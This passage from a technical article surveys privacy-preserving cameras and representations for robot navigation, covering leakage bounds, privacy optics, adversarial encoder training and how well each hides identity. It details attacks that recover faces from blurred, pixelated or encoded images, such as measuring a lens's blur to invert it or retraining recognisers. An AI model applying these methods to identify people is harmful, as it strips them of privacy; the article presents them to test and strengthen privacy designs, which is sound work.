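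Repeated releases have the same effect, because their leakage can add up. Ten one-bit answers can form 1,024 different sequences, enough in principle to give each of 1,000 people a separate one. At one answer per second, the guarantee no longer holds after ten seconds. An attacker may still be unable to name anyone, because someone who stands still may produce the same bit ten times, and the pattern may be unrelated to their identity. But the designer would have to show this by measurement, because the bit count no longer proves it.

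Adding noise is not always a good substitute for sending fewer bits. Issa and colleagues show that if a quantity can take any real value, adding independent noise to it leaves the maximal leakage infinite, because values far enough apart remain distinguishable. A camera that adds noise to its vectors must therefore also limit the range of their values to get a finite bound on maximal leakage.

They found a similar result for the timing of data packets, which can reveal what someone is typing. Delaying each packet by a random amount leaked more than collecting packets and sending a capped number of them at fixed intervals. A designer could reduce the leakage per second as far as desired by making the intervals longer. A camera could likewise send an update every ten seconds, but that is too slow for a robot that has to avoid hitting people.

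### Does navigation have a definite answer?

Theorem 2 has an exception. If the correct answer is a deterministic function of the image, meaning that the same image always has the same answer, the camera can compute that answer and release nothing else. The representation is then the answer itself, so it contains no additional information and satisfies the principle with γ = 0.

Whether steering a robot falls under this exception depends on what counts as the answer. If it is the true state of the corridor, the exception probably does not apply. A glass door or a low box may not show up in a picture of 45 by 60 pixels, so the same image may occur whether the corridor is clear or blocked. Some images might still rule out "clear", for instance if a cupboard has fallen across the whole corridor. The theorem would still apply, because Issa and colleagues showed that it needs only one answer that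 is possible for every image. "Blocked" is such an answer if no image can exclude a pane of glass.

Alternatively, the answer could be whatever the installed software outputs, right or wrong. A fixed program without randomness always gives the same output for the same input, so releasing only this output satisfies the principle perfectly. But everything in the output then counts as fundamental leakage, including mistakes and quirks. For example, when two routes are equally short, a network might go left for one person and right for another. An attacker could learn from this difference, but it would not count as a leak under the definition. The bit count would still limit how much a single move could reveal.

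A more practical obstacle is that the ceiling camera cannot work out a move such as "go left" from its own image and release only that, because the move also depends on the other views, the map and where the robot is going. Combining these inputs requires either a party that everyone trusts or an encrypted protocol that reveals only the move.

Without either, the camera must send something that works for every robot position and every destination. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a study of how representations serve later tasks, defines the coarsest deterministic description of the input that is sufficient for every task in a given family, and shows that a larger family can require a finer description. For a robot that may start anywhere and go anywhere, that description is roughly a map of the free floor. Such a map can contain hundreds of bits and changes whenever somebody moves, so counting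 bits gives no protection.

However, it may still be impossible to identify people from such a map. *Beyond Task Success* also shows that if a representation loses a distinction that a family of tasks requires, at least one of those tasks becomes impossible wherever that distinction matters. The paper treats this as a loss because it is about making representations reusable, but a privacy designer wants identification to become impossible in this way. If two people of the same build, walking the same path, always produce the same map, nobody can use the map to tell them apart. The designer still has to check that the lost distinctions are the ones that identify people.

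### What it costs to hide one attribute

A building's management may be content to hide identity, or a few sensitive attributes, and accept that some obscure property of the image leaks. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, worked out what this costs for a single two-valued attribute A. They measure the attacker's advantage as

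Adv = max | P(attacker answers 1 | A = 1) − P(attacker answers 1 | A = 0) |

where the maximum is over all possible attackers. An advantage of 0 means that the representation contains nothing about A, and 1 means that the attacker is never wrong.

The cost depends on how differently the task label behaves in the two groups. Zhao and colleagues measure this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence D, which is 0 if the label has the same distribution in both groups and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. If Adv is no larger than D, the task error rates in the two groups satisfy

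Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ ½ (√D − √Adv)²

Suppose the robot must leave extra room for wheelchair users, so the path counts as blocked 80% of the time when one is in view and 20% of the time otherwise. D is then about 0.28. If the representation hides wheelchair use completely, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.14.

The actual error in this example is much higher. A network that cannot distinguish the groups has to answer "blocked" equally often in both. That rate must differ from the groups' true rates, 80% and 20%, by a total of at least 60 percentage points, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.6, which is too high for the robot to be useful.

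Identity can be easier to hide than presence. If Maria and her colleague block the path equally often, D is 0 for the question of which of them is present, and the bound requires no loss of accuracy. If the image also determines the label, releasing only the label gives perfect accuracy and no information about which of them it was. Zhao and colleagues' result therefore does not rule out a camera that steers robots without identifying people. It is much more restrictive for a camera that hides whether anybody is there, because people are often what blocks the path.

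*Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) studies releases that must contain exactly zero information about one chosen attribute and only a limited amount about the image. A constant output always meets these conditions, but whether any useful output does depends on how the image, the task and the attribute are related. The study's central quantity is how useful a release can be for the task under these conditions. Estimating it for the corridor would require data on the people who walk there.

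In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, no method achieved both good accuracy and good concealment. One set of experiments used more than 20,000 face photographs from UTKFace, and the task was to predict gender while hiding age and ethnicity. Adversarial training gave the best compromises. Local differential privacy also hid the attributes effectively, but could greatly reduce accuracy.

### Local differential privacy asks for more

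Local differential privacy requires the encoder to randomise its output so that every output is nearly as likely for any one image as for any other. For all images x and x′ and every output z,

P(z | x) ≤ 2^ε · P(z | x′)

(The usual definition uses powers of e instead of 2.) Seeing the output can then change the odds between any two images, and so between any two people, by a factor of at most 2^ε. Stadler and colleagues proved that an encoder with this property also satisfies the least-privilege principle with γ = ε. This gives designers a known way to meet the principle. Under the assumption of Theorem 2, it also limits usefulness to at most ε.

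Some researchers had hoped that least-privilege representations would offer similar protection to local differential privacy with less loss of accuracy. Stadler and colleagues conclude that this is impossible in the setting of Theorem 2, since both face the same trade-off. Their proof shows that both have the same upper limit on usefulness, but an encoder cannot always reach that limit under local differential privacy.

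A release that outputs "blocked" or "clear" can be 95% accurate and stay within a maximal leakage budget of 0.93 bits. Under local differential privacy with ε = 0.93 bits, no output may be more than 1.9 times as likely for one image as for another, which limits accuracy to about 65.5%. Reaching 95% would require an ε of about 4.25 bits. A least-privilege guarantee can therefore allow much higher accuracy than local differential privacy at the same nominal budget, but it is a weaker guarantee.

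Local differential privacy adds protection in rare cases. In the earlier example, an employee appears in one image out of 1,000, and the representation always flags them. The flag has two values, so its maximal leakage is one bit, but a raised flag identifies the employee with certainty. Local differential privacy rules out such a flag for any ε, because the flag has zero probability of being raised for anyone else.

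A measure called pointwise maximal leakage lies between the two. It limits the gain from each output separately, and for the raised flag it would be about 10 bits. Unlike differential privacy, it can permit outputs that some inputs never produce. *Worst-Case Utility Privacy Mechanism via Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2026) uses this to improve worst-case usefulness when the limit is loose enough. A corridor camera could then send "clear" only for images in which the path looks clear, which local differential privacy forbids.

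### Separating what matters, or only scrambling it

Another approach is to find the part of the scene that matters for the task and export only that. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is possible in principle under broad conditions. The proof assumes that hidden variables generate each observation and that the observation determines those variables. It shows that a penalty favouring few connections between variables and tasks can separate the variables relevant to a task from the rest. In the paper's driving example, planning depends on the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, but not on car colour.

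This result is called "identifiability", which here means recovering the variables, not recognising people. It assumes unlimited data and places no limit on an attacker. It could help a designer decide what to leave out of the corridor representation, such as faces and clothing. But people's positions and speeds would stay in, and someone's usual route or way of walking may be enough to recognise them.

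In *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead tried to produce data that only one chosen classifier can use. Their encoder compresses an image to 512 numbers and sets to zero those that matter little to the chosen classifier. A decoder, trained only to make that classifier answer correctly, then turns the rest into a new image. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, the chosen classifier was right up to 72.23% of the time. Other classifiers scored below 2% on the same altered images, compared with 1% for random guessing.

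Anyone who has a copy of the chosen classifier can still go from 1% to 72%, a gain of about 6.2 bits, so the information is not gone. An attacker could also train a new classifier on altered images. Guo and colleagues did not test this, and they state that their method offers no formal guarantee. *Beyond Task Success* gives a reason to expect such an attack to work. In its experiments, reversible changes that differed from sample to sample made representations much less useful for new tasks, and undoing the changes restored their usefulness.

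## Cameras that do not record a recognisable face

Even a camera that exports only a scrambled vector, or a single bit, usually records a clear picture first, which a thief or the building's management could copy. Engineers can avoid this by using optics that remove the detail distinguishing one face from another before the light reaches the sensor, so that no clear raw image exists.

### How optics blur a scene

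No camera focuses perfectly. Light from a single point in the scene spreads over a small patch of the sensor, and the pattern it makes there is the camera's point spread function. The usual model of the recorded image is

x̃ = h ∗ x + η

where x is a perfectly sharp picture, h is the point spread function and η is random noise from the sensor. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which replaces every point of the sharp picture with a copy of h, scaled to that point's brightness, and adds up the copies where they overlap. Suppose h leaves half of a point's light in its own pixel and sends a quarter to the pixel on each side. A row of pixels with the values 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 then becomes 0, 2, 4, 2, 0.

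A wide h destroys fine detail, such as the edge of a lip, but keeps coarse shapes, such as a body in front of a wall. Face recognition depends heavily on fine detail, whereas a robot can often navigate using coarse shapes alone.

### A lens trained against a face recogniser

An out-of-focus lens hides faces, but its blur can look almost the same at two metres as at eight, so a network cannot use it to judge distance. Tasneem, Milione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Phase Mask for Privacy-Preserving Passive Depth Estimation*, designed a blur that hides faces and still reveals depth, the distance from the camera to each point in the scene. They put a phase mask in the lens's aperture. This is a transparent plate with a relief on its surface, at most about 1.5 micrometres high, which delays light by different amounts in different places and so changes the point spread function. A suitable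 relief produces a different pattern for each distance. Leaving out the noise, the image is then

x̃ = Σ_z h_z ∗ x_z

where x_z is the part of the scene at distance z and h_z is the pattern for that distance.

Tasneem and colleagues simulated this process and treated the heights of the relief as adjustable numbers, like the weights of a network. They looked for heights that minimise

L_depth − 0.01 · L_face

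where L_depth is the error of a network that estimates depth from the blurred image, and L_face is the error of an opponent that tries to recognise faces in it. Training alternated between two steps. One adjusted the relief and the depth network together, and the other let the opponent adapt to the new blur. This is adversarial training with the relief in the place of an encoder. Once the relief was final, the researchers trained the face recognisers again on its images, to allow for an attacker who has a large set of labelled pictures from the same camera.

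A recogniser named the right person 80.1% of the time with sharp images. This fell to 5.3% with the final design, averaged over distances from 1 to 10 metres. The estimated depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for 84.69% of pixels, comparable to the best methods for sharp images at the time.

The plate's trained relief did less to hide faces than these figures suggest. On a sensor of 64 by 64 pixels, defocus alone cut recognition to 21.7%, and adding the plate cut it only to 20.5%. The plate mainly made good depth estimates possible again. Most of the remaining drop in recognition came from reducing the sensor to 16 by 16 pixels, which hardly affected the depth maps.

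About a tenth of the light passes straight through such a plate and forms an ordinary image on top of the blurred one. Designers of earlier depth cameras could ignore this light, but here it might show a face. The researchers therefore focused the lens at 10 centimetres, so that the ordinary image of anyone at least a metre away is badly out of focus.

They also built the camera and photographed 20 people at five distances. Depth accuracy in real scenes was 83.73%, close to the simulation. To test privacy, they measured how often an attacker scores two pictures of the same person as more alike than two pictures of different people. Guessing gives 50%. The best attacker achieved 59%, compared with 89% on sharp images. A separate simulated test gave 67%, so some information about identity remains. A network trained to undo the blur recovered hair colour and skin tone but got the eyes, nose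 and mouth wrong. On a floor where 20 people work, hair colour and skin tone could narrow the search considerably.

The design does little to prevent secondary uses that depend on movement. A network using the camera's images and depth maps recognised what people were doing in 70.5% of clips, compared with 79.1% for a conventional colour-and-depth camera.

### Undoing the blur with a point of light

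The relief on the plate never changes, so the blur doesn't either. An attacker who can get at the camera, or perhaps buy the same model, can photograph a single point of light in a dark room. The picture is the camera's point spread function. *Learning a Dynamic Privacy-preserving Camera Robust to Inversion Attacks* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2024) showed how much an attacker can do with it.

Any picture is a sum of striped patterns, some broad and some fine. Blurring multiplies the strength of the k-th pattern by a factor Λ_k, which anyone can calculate from h. The attacker divides by the same factor to recover the original strength. This division also enlarges the noise, and the expected error is

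σ² Σ_k 1/|Λ_k|²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose the noise is 1% of full brightness. If the blur weakens a pattern to a tenth of its strength, the division raises the noise to 10%, and the pattern may still be visible. If the blur weakens it to a thousandth, the noise ends up ten times as strong as full brightness, and the pattern is lost. Blurring therefore protects only the detail that it pushes below the noise.

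Cheng and colleagues tested inversion on simulated pictures of 175 public figures, using a method that also smooths away some of the noise. A recogniser correctly identified 96% of the sharp pictures, compared with about 0.6% for guessing. Inversion raised recognition from 14% to 72% for an out-of-focus lens, and from 9% to 65% for a lens that other researchers had trained to hide faces while showing people's poses. Earlier studies had tested such cameras against attackers who did not know the blur. Cheng and colleagues found that such attacks barely improved the pictures, so the earlier results had made these cameras look safer than they were.

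They did not attack the phase-mask camera. Its design has only 16 by 16 pixels. Each pixel merges the detail that falls on it, and knowing the blur is not enough to separate that detail. However, Tasneem and colleagues' prototype used an ordinary high-resolution sensor and shrank the images in software. An attacker who obtained the images before this step would only have to undo the blur.

### A blur that changes with every picture

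Cheng and colleagues replaced the fixed optics with a spatial light modulator to defeat inversion. This is a small liquid-crystal panel whose cells delay light by programmable amounts. Before each picture, a network turns a random code into 350 settings for the panel. They trained this network to produce patterns that keep face recognition below 10%, leave the camera useful, resist inversion and differ widely from one another. An attacker can use a point of light to measure any number of patterns, but the next picture will use a different one.

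In the test, the attacker had 64 patterns, tried each on a picture and kept the best reconstruction. Recognition rose only from 9% to 14%. Even this test favoured the attacker a little, because the researchers chose the best reconstruction by comparing it with the original, which a real attacker would not have. When the attacker had the exact pattern, recognition reached 54%. The changing blur did not make the camera less useful than a fixed one. On a standard object detection test, it scored 36.0 out of 100, compared with 33.9 for the pose lens and 8.2 for a 32-by-32-pixel camera.

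An attacker who knows how the network generates its patterns could mount a stronger attack by searching for the pattern that makes a particular picture look natural, instead of trying 64 at random. The attacks tested used only one picture at a time, but a person who stands still in the corridor provides several pictures with different blurs, and detail that one pattern removes may survive in another. The prototype is also not ready to be mounted on a ceiling, because it fills part of a laboratory bench and needs polarised light of nearly a single colour.

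### Sending features to different pixels

In *PrivateEye*, Boloor, Lin and colleagues (2025) used optics to separate information about a scene instead of blurring it. They simulated a stack of patterned transparent plates, known as a diffractive optical neural network. Light spreads and mixes as it passes through the stack, so each pixel receives a weighted combination of light from many parts of the scene. They trained the plates to send information about whether someone is smiling to the top left corner of the sensor, and information about their gender to the bottom right. The sensor reads only one corner and ignores 90% to 99% of its pixels.

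To train the plates, they computed a heat map A for each task, which shows how much a classifier relies on each part of the image. They then added a penalty

Σ_ij A_ij · d(ij, corner)

where d is the distance from position ij to the corner assigned to that task. The penalty is small only if the classifier can find what it needs close to its corner.

Boloor and colleagues report that this lowered accuracy by about 2% on the permitted task and about 35% on the private one. In one comparison on small greyscale portraits, a classifier detected smiles with 85.4% accuracy, while an attacker inferred gender with 62.7% accuracy. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 58.1% of the time, so the camera's output held little information about gender. With an earlier optical design, the attacker's accuracy was 75.2% at about the same accuracy for smiles.

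The faces in these portraits were well aligned and centred. The plates can only add up light in fixed proportions, and Boloor and colleagues found that they leak more private information when the position of the face varies between pictures. People in a corridor are rarely in the centre of the image. The designer also has to choose the attributes in advance, as with the censoring methods that Song and Shmatikov tested.

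### Changing the camera's colours

Special optics are expensive, and many ordinary cameras are already in use. *Campro* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) hides faces using settings that most camera modules already have. A module contains a sensor and a small processor that corrects the sensor's colours. One setting is a table of nine numbers that mixes red, green and blue into new values. Another is a curve that maps each input brightness to an output brightness, which the researchers adjusted at 32 points. They trained both settings to make faces hard for a face recogniser to identify while keeping people easy to detect.

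The resulting pictures have strange colours but sharp outlines. Zhu and colleagues tested ten face recognisers on a gallery of 10,126 celebrities, and average accuracy fell from 84.3% to 0.3%. The person detection score fell moderately, from 0.578 out of 1 on normal images to 0.475. At a similar level of protection, an out-of-focus camera scored 0.395 and a low-resolution one 0.284. The settings also worked on a real camera, which the researchers pointed at photographs on a monitor.

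An attacker who learns the settings can do much better than 0.3%. Zhu and colleagues trained 40 recognisers on altered images, and the best was right 19.5% of the time. When they chose the settings without letting the opponent keep adapting, one standard recogniser still identified 40.4% of faces, compared with 1.5% under the full method.

In CamPro, the sensor still produces a clear raw image, and the processor alters the colours after digitisation but before the picture leaves the camera module. This can stop a malicious app or a hacked operating system from obtaining a clear face, as long as neither can change the settings.

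### Sixteen by sixteen pixels, or only two

A sensor with very few pixels is a simpler way to avoid recording detail. In *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB Inputs*, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2025) had a robot look for a sofa, chair, table or painting using 16-by-16-pixel pictures. One network enlarged each picture, and another labelled every part of it as floor, wall, furniture and so on. The robot reached its target in 34 of 40 trials, compared with 37 of 40 for a system using 384-by-384-pixel pictures.

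Their evidence on privacy is weaker. They gave a vision-language model 130 pictures of faces, debit cards, passports and private chats. When they asked whether a picture contained private information, the model answered no for 48% of the 16-by-16 versions. When they asked whether it contained readable private information, the model answered no for all the 16-by-16 versions, but also for 12% of the full-size faces and 43% of the full-size debit cards. The researchers do not claim a formal guarantee, and they did not test a face recogniser trained on tiny images. Such a test matters because computers can use pictures that people cannot, as Cheng and colleagues found when their detectors worked quite well on images that were nearly unintelligible to a human.

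A camera with few pixels is not necessarily safe. A 16-by-16 picture with three one-byte colour values per pixel holds 16 × 16 × 3 × 8 = 6,144 bits, while about 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion. Most of the bits describe walls and floor, but even a face that covers only three pixels takes up 72 bits. Lighting and noise will account for much of this, and how much of the rest depends on identity has to be measured. Cheng and colleagues measured this for a camera with 32 by 32 pixels. The recogniser correctly named 7% of the 175 public figures, about twelve times as many as guessing would.

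The number of pixels on the face also depends on how close the person is. In the second part of *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences*, 149 participants judged the resolution at which a robot's pictures no longer contained private information. The most common answer was 32 by 32 pixels when the private object was more than 3 metres away, and 16 by 16 at about 1 metre. The paper proposes that robots lower their resolution as they approach. Distance is less of a problem for a ceiling camera because nobody can walk right up to it.

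Adding a depth sensor makes up for much of the lost detail. In *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB*, a network that labelled indoor scenes using only 16-by-12-pixel colour images scored 40.6 out of 100. A new network that also used a 640-by-480-pixel depth image scored 72.2, about the same as the best system with full-resolution colour. However, depth alone already gave 68.4, and a detailed depth image shows the shape of everyone in view.

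Klotz and Nayar (2025), in *Minimalist Vision with Freeform Pixels*, went much further and built cameras with a handful of pixels. Each of their "freeform pixels" is a single light detector behind a printed transparent mask, and measures

p = ∬ I(x, y) M(x, y) dx dy

where I is the brightness of the scene at each point and M is how much light the mask lets through there, from 0 to 1. An ordinary pixel measures one small square of the scene, whereas a freeform pixel measures a weighted sum over all of it. This is the same calculation as in the first layer of a neural network, so the researchers could train the masks together with the network that uses the measurements.

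A simulated camera with two such pixels counted up to eight people in a room with a typical error of 0.68 people, about as well as an ordinary camera with 64 by 64 pixels. Eight pixels were enough to determine which of five lights were on with 94.0% accuracy. The prototype can run on the light that falls on it, without a battery.

Klotz and Nayar then trained a network to recognise 100 celebrities from the measurements of 16 pixels designed for counting people. Although each face filled the camera's whole view, the network was right only 2.0% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. They present this as support for their approach, but say it doesn't prove privacy. The test used single pictures, whereas the camera can take 30 readings a second, which together can reveal more than one reading does.

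### Recognising blurred and pixelated faces

Many organisations blur or pixelate faces in software instead of changing the camera. Researchers have long doubted that this protects privacy. Neustaedter, Greenberg and Boyle concluded in 2006 that blurring fails to protect privacy in video calls from home. *Privacy Blur* (2025) describes early attacks that read blurred or pixelated letters and digits without restoring them. The attacker collects examples of each digit, obscures them in the same way, and checks which ones the unknown picture resembles most. An attacker can use the same method on faces, for example by pixelating staff photographs and comparing them with the pixelated face.

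Giving attackers gallery pictures taken with the same altered colours does not always help them much. When Zhu and colleagues did this, accuracy rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%, because the standard recognisers could not extract useful features from such pictures. Attackers did far better when they retrained the recognisers.

Newer attacks try to restore the picture first. *Privacy Blur* approximately reverses the blur of widely used image software, even though this software loses some precision by rounding its results. It found pixelation safer, because averaging a block of pixels permanently destroys information. With suitable settings, the attacks were much less effective on pixelated digits and number plates than on blurred ones. The settings matter because small blocks leave most of a face intact.

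*A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (2026) describes a system for surveillance pictures in which fewer than 30 pixels separate the eyes. The system does not require information about how the picture was blurred. One model removes noise and blur, and a second generates the missing facial detail and is designed to preserve the person's identity.

Generated detail can make a picture look convincing without making it correct. When Zhu and colleagues applied an existing face-restoration program to their altered images, it produced a clear face of a different person. A security guard who searches the staff gallery with such a face could accuse an innocent colleague. Better restoration therefore doesn't always improve identification, and it can make a failed identification more harmful.

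### Who can lift the restriction

These designs differ most in how easily the building's management could undo them.

| Design | How the operator could lift the restriction |
|---|---|
| Fixed phase mask | replace the lens, or measure the blur and invert it |
| Changing blur | record the pattern used, or set the panel to leave the image sharp |
| Diffractive plates | read the rest of the pixels |
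| CamPro | restore the normal colour settings |
| Low resolution in software | skip the shrinking step |
| Sensor with few pixels | replace the sensor |
| Freeform pixels | slide in a different mask |

Cheng and colleagues assume that nobody can break into the camera to learn the patterns, which is reasonable if the adversary is a thief but not if it is an operator with full control of the software. In their prototype, the main lens forms a sharp image before the panel blurs it. Boloor and colleagues present the choice of corner as an advantage because the same plates can serve either task after installation. This also means that management could switch from detecting smiles to inferring gender without changing the optics. Klotz and Nayar suggest replacing the printed masks with a liquid-crystal display, which would let software change the task from one moment to the next.

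Fixed optics avoid this problem, but the designer has to choose them before the camera is installed, and the choice affects every later use. If a parcel disappears, a 16-by-16 picture probably will not show who took it. If management later wants the camera to check whether someone lying on the floor is injured, the picture may lack the necessary detail. The optics may not even suit the designated task if its requirements change. Tasneem and colleagues' depth maps are too smooth to show very fine detail, so a new robot that has to avoid thin cables might need a different camera.

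Freeform pixels are especially specific to the room they are trained for. Klotz and Nayar filmed the room in their experiment for an hour with an ordinary camera, labelled the number of people and the state of the door in each frame, and then trained the masks. An organisation that rearranges its offices might have to repeat this, and would then have an hour of clear video to protect or delete.

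## Training or editing features so that identity cannot be read

If a building already has ordinary cameras, engineers can restrict the representation instead of the optics. They can train the encoder to produce vectors that help steer a robot but don't help identify anyone, or they can take a trained encoder and remove the part of each vector that differs between people. Neither method restricts the building's managers, who still have the clear video.

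### Training an encoder against an opponent

Adversarial training involves three networks. The encoder E turns an image into a representation. A task network T uses the representation to choose the robot's move, and an opponent A uses the same representation to guess who is in view. The designer looks for the encoder and task network that minimise

L_task(E, T) − λ · min_A L_id(E, A)

L_task is the loss for the move and L_id is the loss for identity. The inner minimum is the loss of the best possible opponent. This term is subtracted, so the total falls as that opponent's loss rises, and λ determines how much this counts compared with steering.

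Nobody can compute the best opponent exactly, so training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the encoder fixed and adjust the opponent so that it names people more accurately.
2. Keep the opponent fixed and adjust the encoder and task network so that the total becomes smaller.

The training program repeats these steps on new batches of images, and the designer discards the opponent at the end.

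To see the effect of λ, suppose that 20 people work on the floor and that training could end with any of three encoders:

| What the encoder keeps | Task loss | Best opponent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| faces, clothing and outlines | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| mostly outlines | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| nothing (its output never changes) | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The losses in the last row are those of guessing among five moves and 20 people. The first encoder has the lowest total when λ is below about 0.06, the second when λ is between 0.06 and 6.5, and the third when λ is above 6.5. The third encoder hides identity perfectly but gives the robot no information. Designers usually try several values of λ and compare the results.

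Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, used this scheme to hide gender and race in personal records, and to remove surnames written on pictures of faces. They called it unrealistic to expect the opponent to reach its optimum. They also found that the two sides need to be well matched, because the encoder gets almost no signal about which small change would help if the opponent is far superior, and a misleading signal if it is very poor. They tried pausing the opponent's training whenever its accuracy passed a threshold such as 90%. This sometimes improved the results, but the encoder then learns to evade an opponent whose training has been deliberately limited.

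### Changing the opponent or the goal

An opponent with a high loss may still have information about the private attribute. If it is wrong every time about an attribute with two values, reversing its answers makes them right every time. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, therefore trained the encoder to make the opponent's probabilities as even as possible (maximising their entropy). In one test on photographs of 38 people, the task was to identify the person, and the private attribute was which of five directions the light came from. An attacker identified the direction 57% of the time after ordinary adversarial training and 40% of the time after the new method, which is still twice the 20% expected from random guessing. Accuracy on the task was 89% in both cases.

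The opponent can also try to reconstruct the picture instead of predicting an attribute. Xiao, Tsai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving and Task-Oriented Representations*, trained an encoder to make such reconstructions differ from the original, measured either pixel by pixel or by comparing the features another network extracts from the two pictures. The designer therefore doesn't need to list every private attribute in advance.

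Gupta, Jaiswal and colleagues, in *Adversarial Mask Generation for Preserving Visual Privacy*, instead removed pixels that the task does not need. A network scores every pixel and keeps a fixed percentage of them. It is trained so that a classifier can do the task with the kept pixels but not with the rest, which requires no identity labels. When the task was to name a person's hair colour, masking reduced accuracy from 89.01% to 85.59%. The similarity between the masked and original faces, measured with the face recogniser FaceNet, fell from 1.00 to 0.35. Blacking out the centre of the picture gave about the same similarity (0.36) but only 78.89% accuracy. However, Gupta and colleagues did not train FaceNet or any other recogniser on masked faces. The method also keeps pixels that are useful for both the task and identification, so a distinctive hairstyle would remain visible.

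*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) uses an encoder with two outputs, one for the task and one that collects identity information. The designer discards the second after training. The paper also changes the entropy goal to put extra weight on confusing each person with the 16 people most similar to them. The method was tested on CelebA, a collection of photographs of 10,177 celebrities, where the task was to predict attributes such as glasses or a smile. When the encoder was trained without an opponent, an attacker named the right person for 75.1% of the photographs. With the new method, this fell to 0.7%, while accuracy on the attributes fell only from 91% to 90%. A new attacker with about twice the capacity reached 0.9%.

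Random guessing among 10,177 people is right about 0.01% of the time, so even 0.9% accuracy is roughly 90 times better than chance. That is a gain of about 6.5 bits of information, more than the 4.3 bits needed to pick one person out of 20. The correct answers may all concern a few people with unusual faces, in which case the other employees on a floor of 20 would be safe, but this can't be determined from the experiment. Klein and Nabi say that nobody can guarantee privacy against every unseen attacker, and they leave the case of people absent from the training data to future work.

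### Hiding thirteen pairs of actors

*Privacy-Preserving Deep Action Recognition* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the more demanding tests of adversarial training on camera images. The videos showed seven actors performing eight interactions, such as pushing, in 13 pairs. The task was to recognise the interaction without revealing which pair was performing it.

Wu and colleagues' encoder turned each frame into an altered frame of the same size. The task network took clips of 16 frames as input, while the opponent took one frame at a time and averaged its predictions over the clip. The version that worked best trained the encoder to make the opponent's probabilities even, much as Roy and Boddeti's method does. Wu and colleagues made the opponent harder to evade in two ways. They replaced it at regular intervals with a new one with random weights, so that the encoder could not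 specialise in confusing a single network. They also trained up to eight opponents at once, and at each step adjusted the encoder against whichever was most confident.

After training the encoder, they froze it and trained ten new attackers on its output, using networks that had not served as opponents. They reported the accuracy of the most successful attacker.

| Treatment of the video | Interaction recognised | Pair identified |
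|---|---|---|
| none | 88.8% | 99.5% |
| faces blacked out | 88.5% | 98.9% |
| resolution reduced by a factor of 16 | 64.4% | 97.2% |
| bodies blacked out along their outlines | 44.6% | 49.5% |
| encoder trained against one opponent | 83.2% | 73.6% |
| one opponent, with restarts | 81.7% | 60.5% |
| eight opponents, with restarts | 82.2% | 47.7% |

Blacking out faces made almost no difference, because the attackers could use bodies and clothes. They also identified nearly every pair at very low resolution, though they had trained on labelled low-resolution video of the same 13 pairs. Adversarial training gave a much better compromise than any of the simple treatments, but the best attacker was still right about six times as often as random guessing among 13 pairs. All ten attackers examined frames separately, so none could use the way a person moves.

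Human judgement is a poor substitute for such attackers. Wu and colleagues also asked 40 volunteers to identify private attributes, such as gender and skin colour, in 30 altered film clips. The volunteers' F1 score fell from 0.97 on the original clips to 0.38 on the altered ones, below the 0.51 for random answers. The automatic attackers were scored on a different scale, and their score on the full set of 515 clips fell only from 77.3 to about 70.

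### Why a failed opponent proves little

Testing an encoder only against the opponent it was trained with can be misleading. An encoder trained against a single opponent still let a fresh attacker identify 73.6% of the pairs. Song and Shmatikov's censored gender classifier also revealed almost as much about identity as the uncensored one.

There is a mathematical reason for this. For a fixed encoder, Roy and Boddeti prove that the best opponent outputs the exact probability of each person given the representation. Its average loss is then the uncertainty about identity that remains. Every other opponent has a loss at least as high, so for any opponent A,

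information about identity ≥ H − L_id(E, A)

where H is the uncertainty about identity before anyone sees the representation. For 20 equally likely people, H is 4.3 bits. If the training opponent's loss is 4.2 bits, the representation contains at least 0.1 bits about identity. If someone later trains a better attacker with a loss of 2 bits, it contained at least 2.3 bits all along. An opponent's failure therefore never gives an upper limit on what leaks.

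Adversarial training also searches for encodings that its opponent cannot decode. Suppose the opponent can only compare weighted sums of two numbers. The encoder might output (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often for Maria, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often for her colleague. Every weighted sum then averages zero for both women. But an attacker can still tell them apart by multiplying the two numbers, which always gives 1 for Maria and −1 for her colleague. Real opponents are more powerful, but an encoder can exploit their limits in the same way.

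A designer who claims that a representation hides identity should freeze the encoder and train several new attacker models on its output, including some that are nonlinear and larger than the adversary used in training. The test should include people whose images were not used in training, because the encoder may have learned to hide only the identities it saw. The designer should report how many true matches the attackers still find at a strict false-accept rate, such as 1 in 10,000. The attackers should also be able to combine many frames of the same person, since anyone with the camera's logs could do so.

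Finally, somebody should try to turn the representation back into an image. A reconstruction may show a name badge or a computer screen that an identity classifier would never look for. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, distinguishes two main methods. One starts with a trial image and adjusts it until the encoder's output for it matches the stolen vector z, which means looking for

x̂ = the image x for which |E(x) − z|² is smallest

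The other method trains a network on many images and their vectors to turn a vector directly into an image. The search works better if the attacker restricts it to pictures that an image generator can produce, because these look realistic. But a realistic result may still show the wrong person, as with restored blurry faces.

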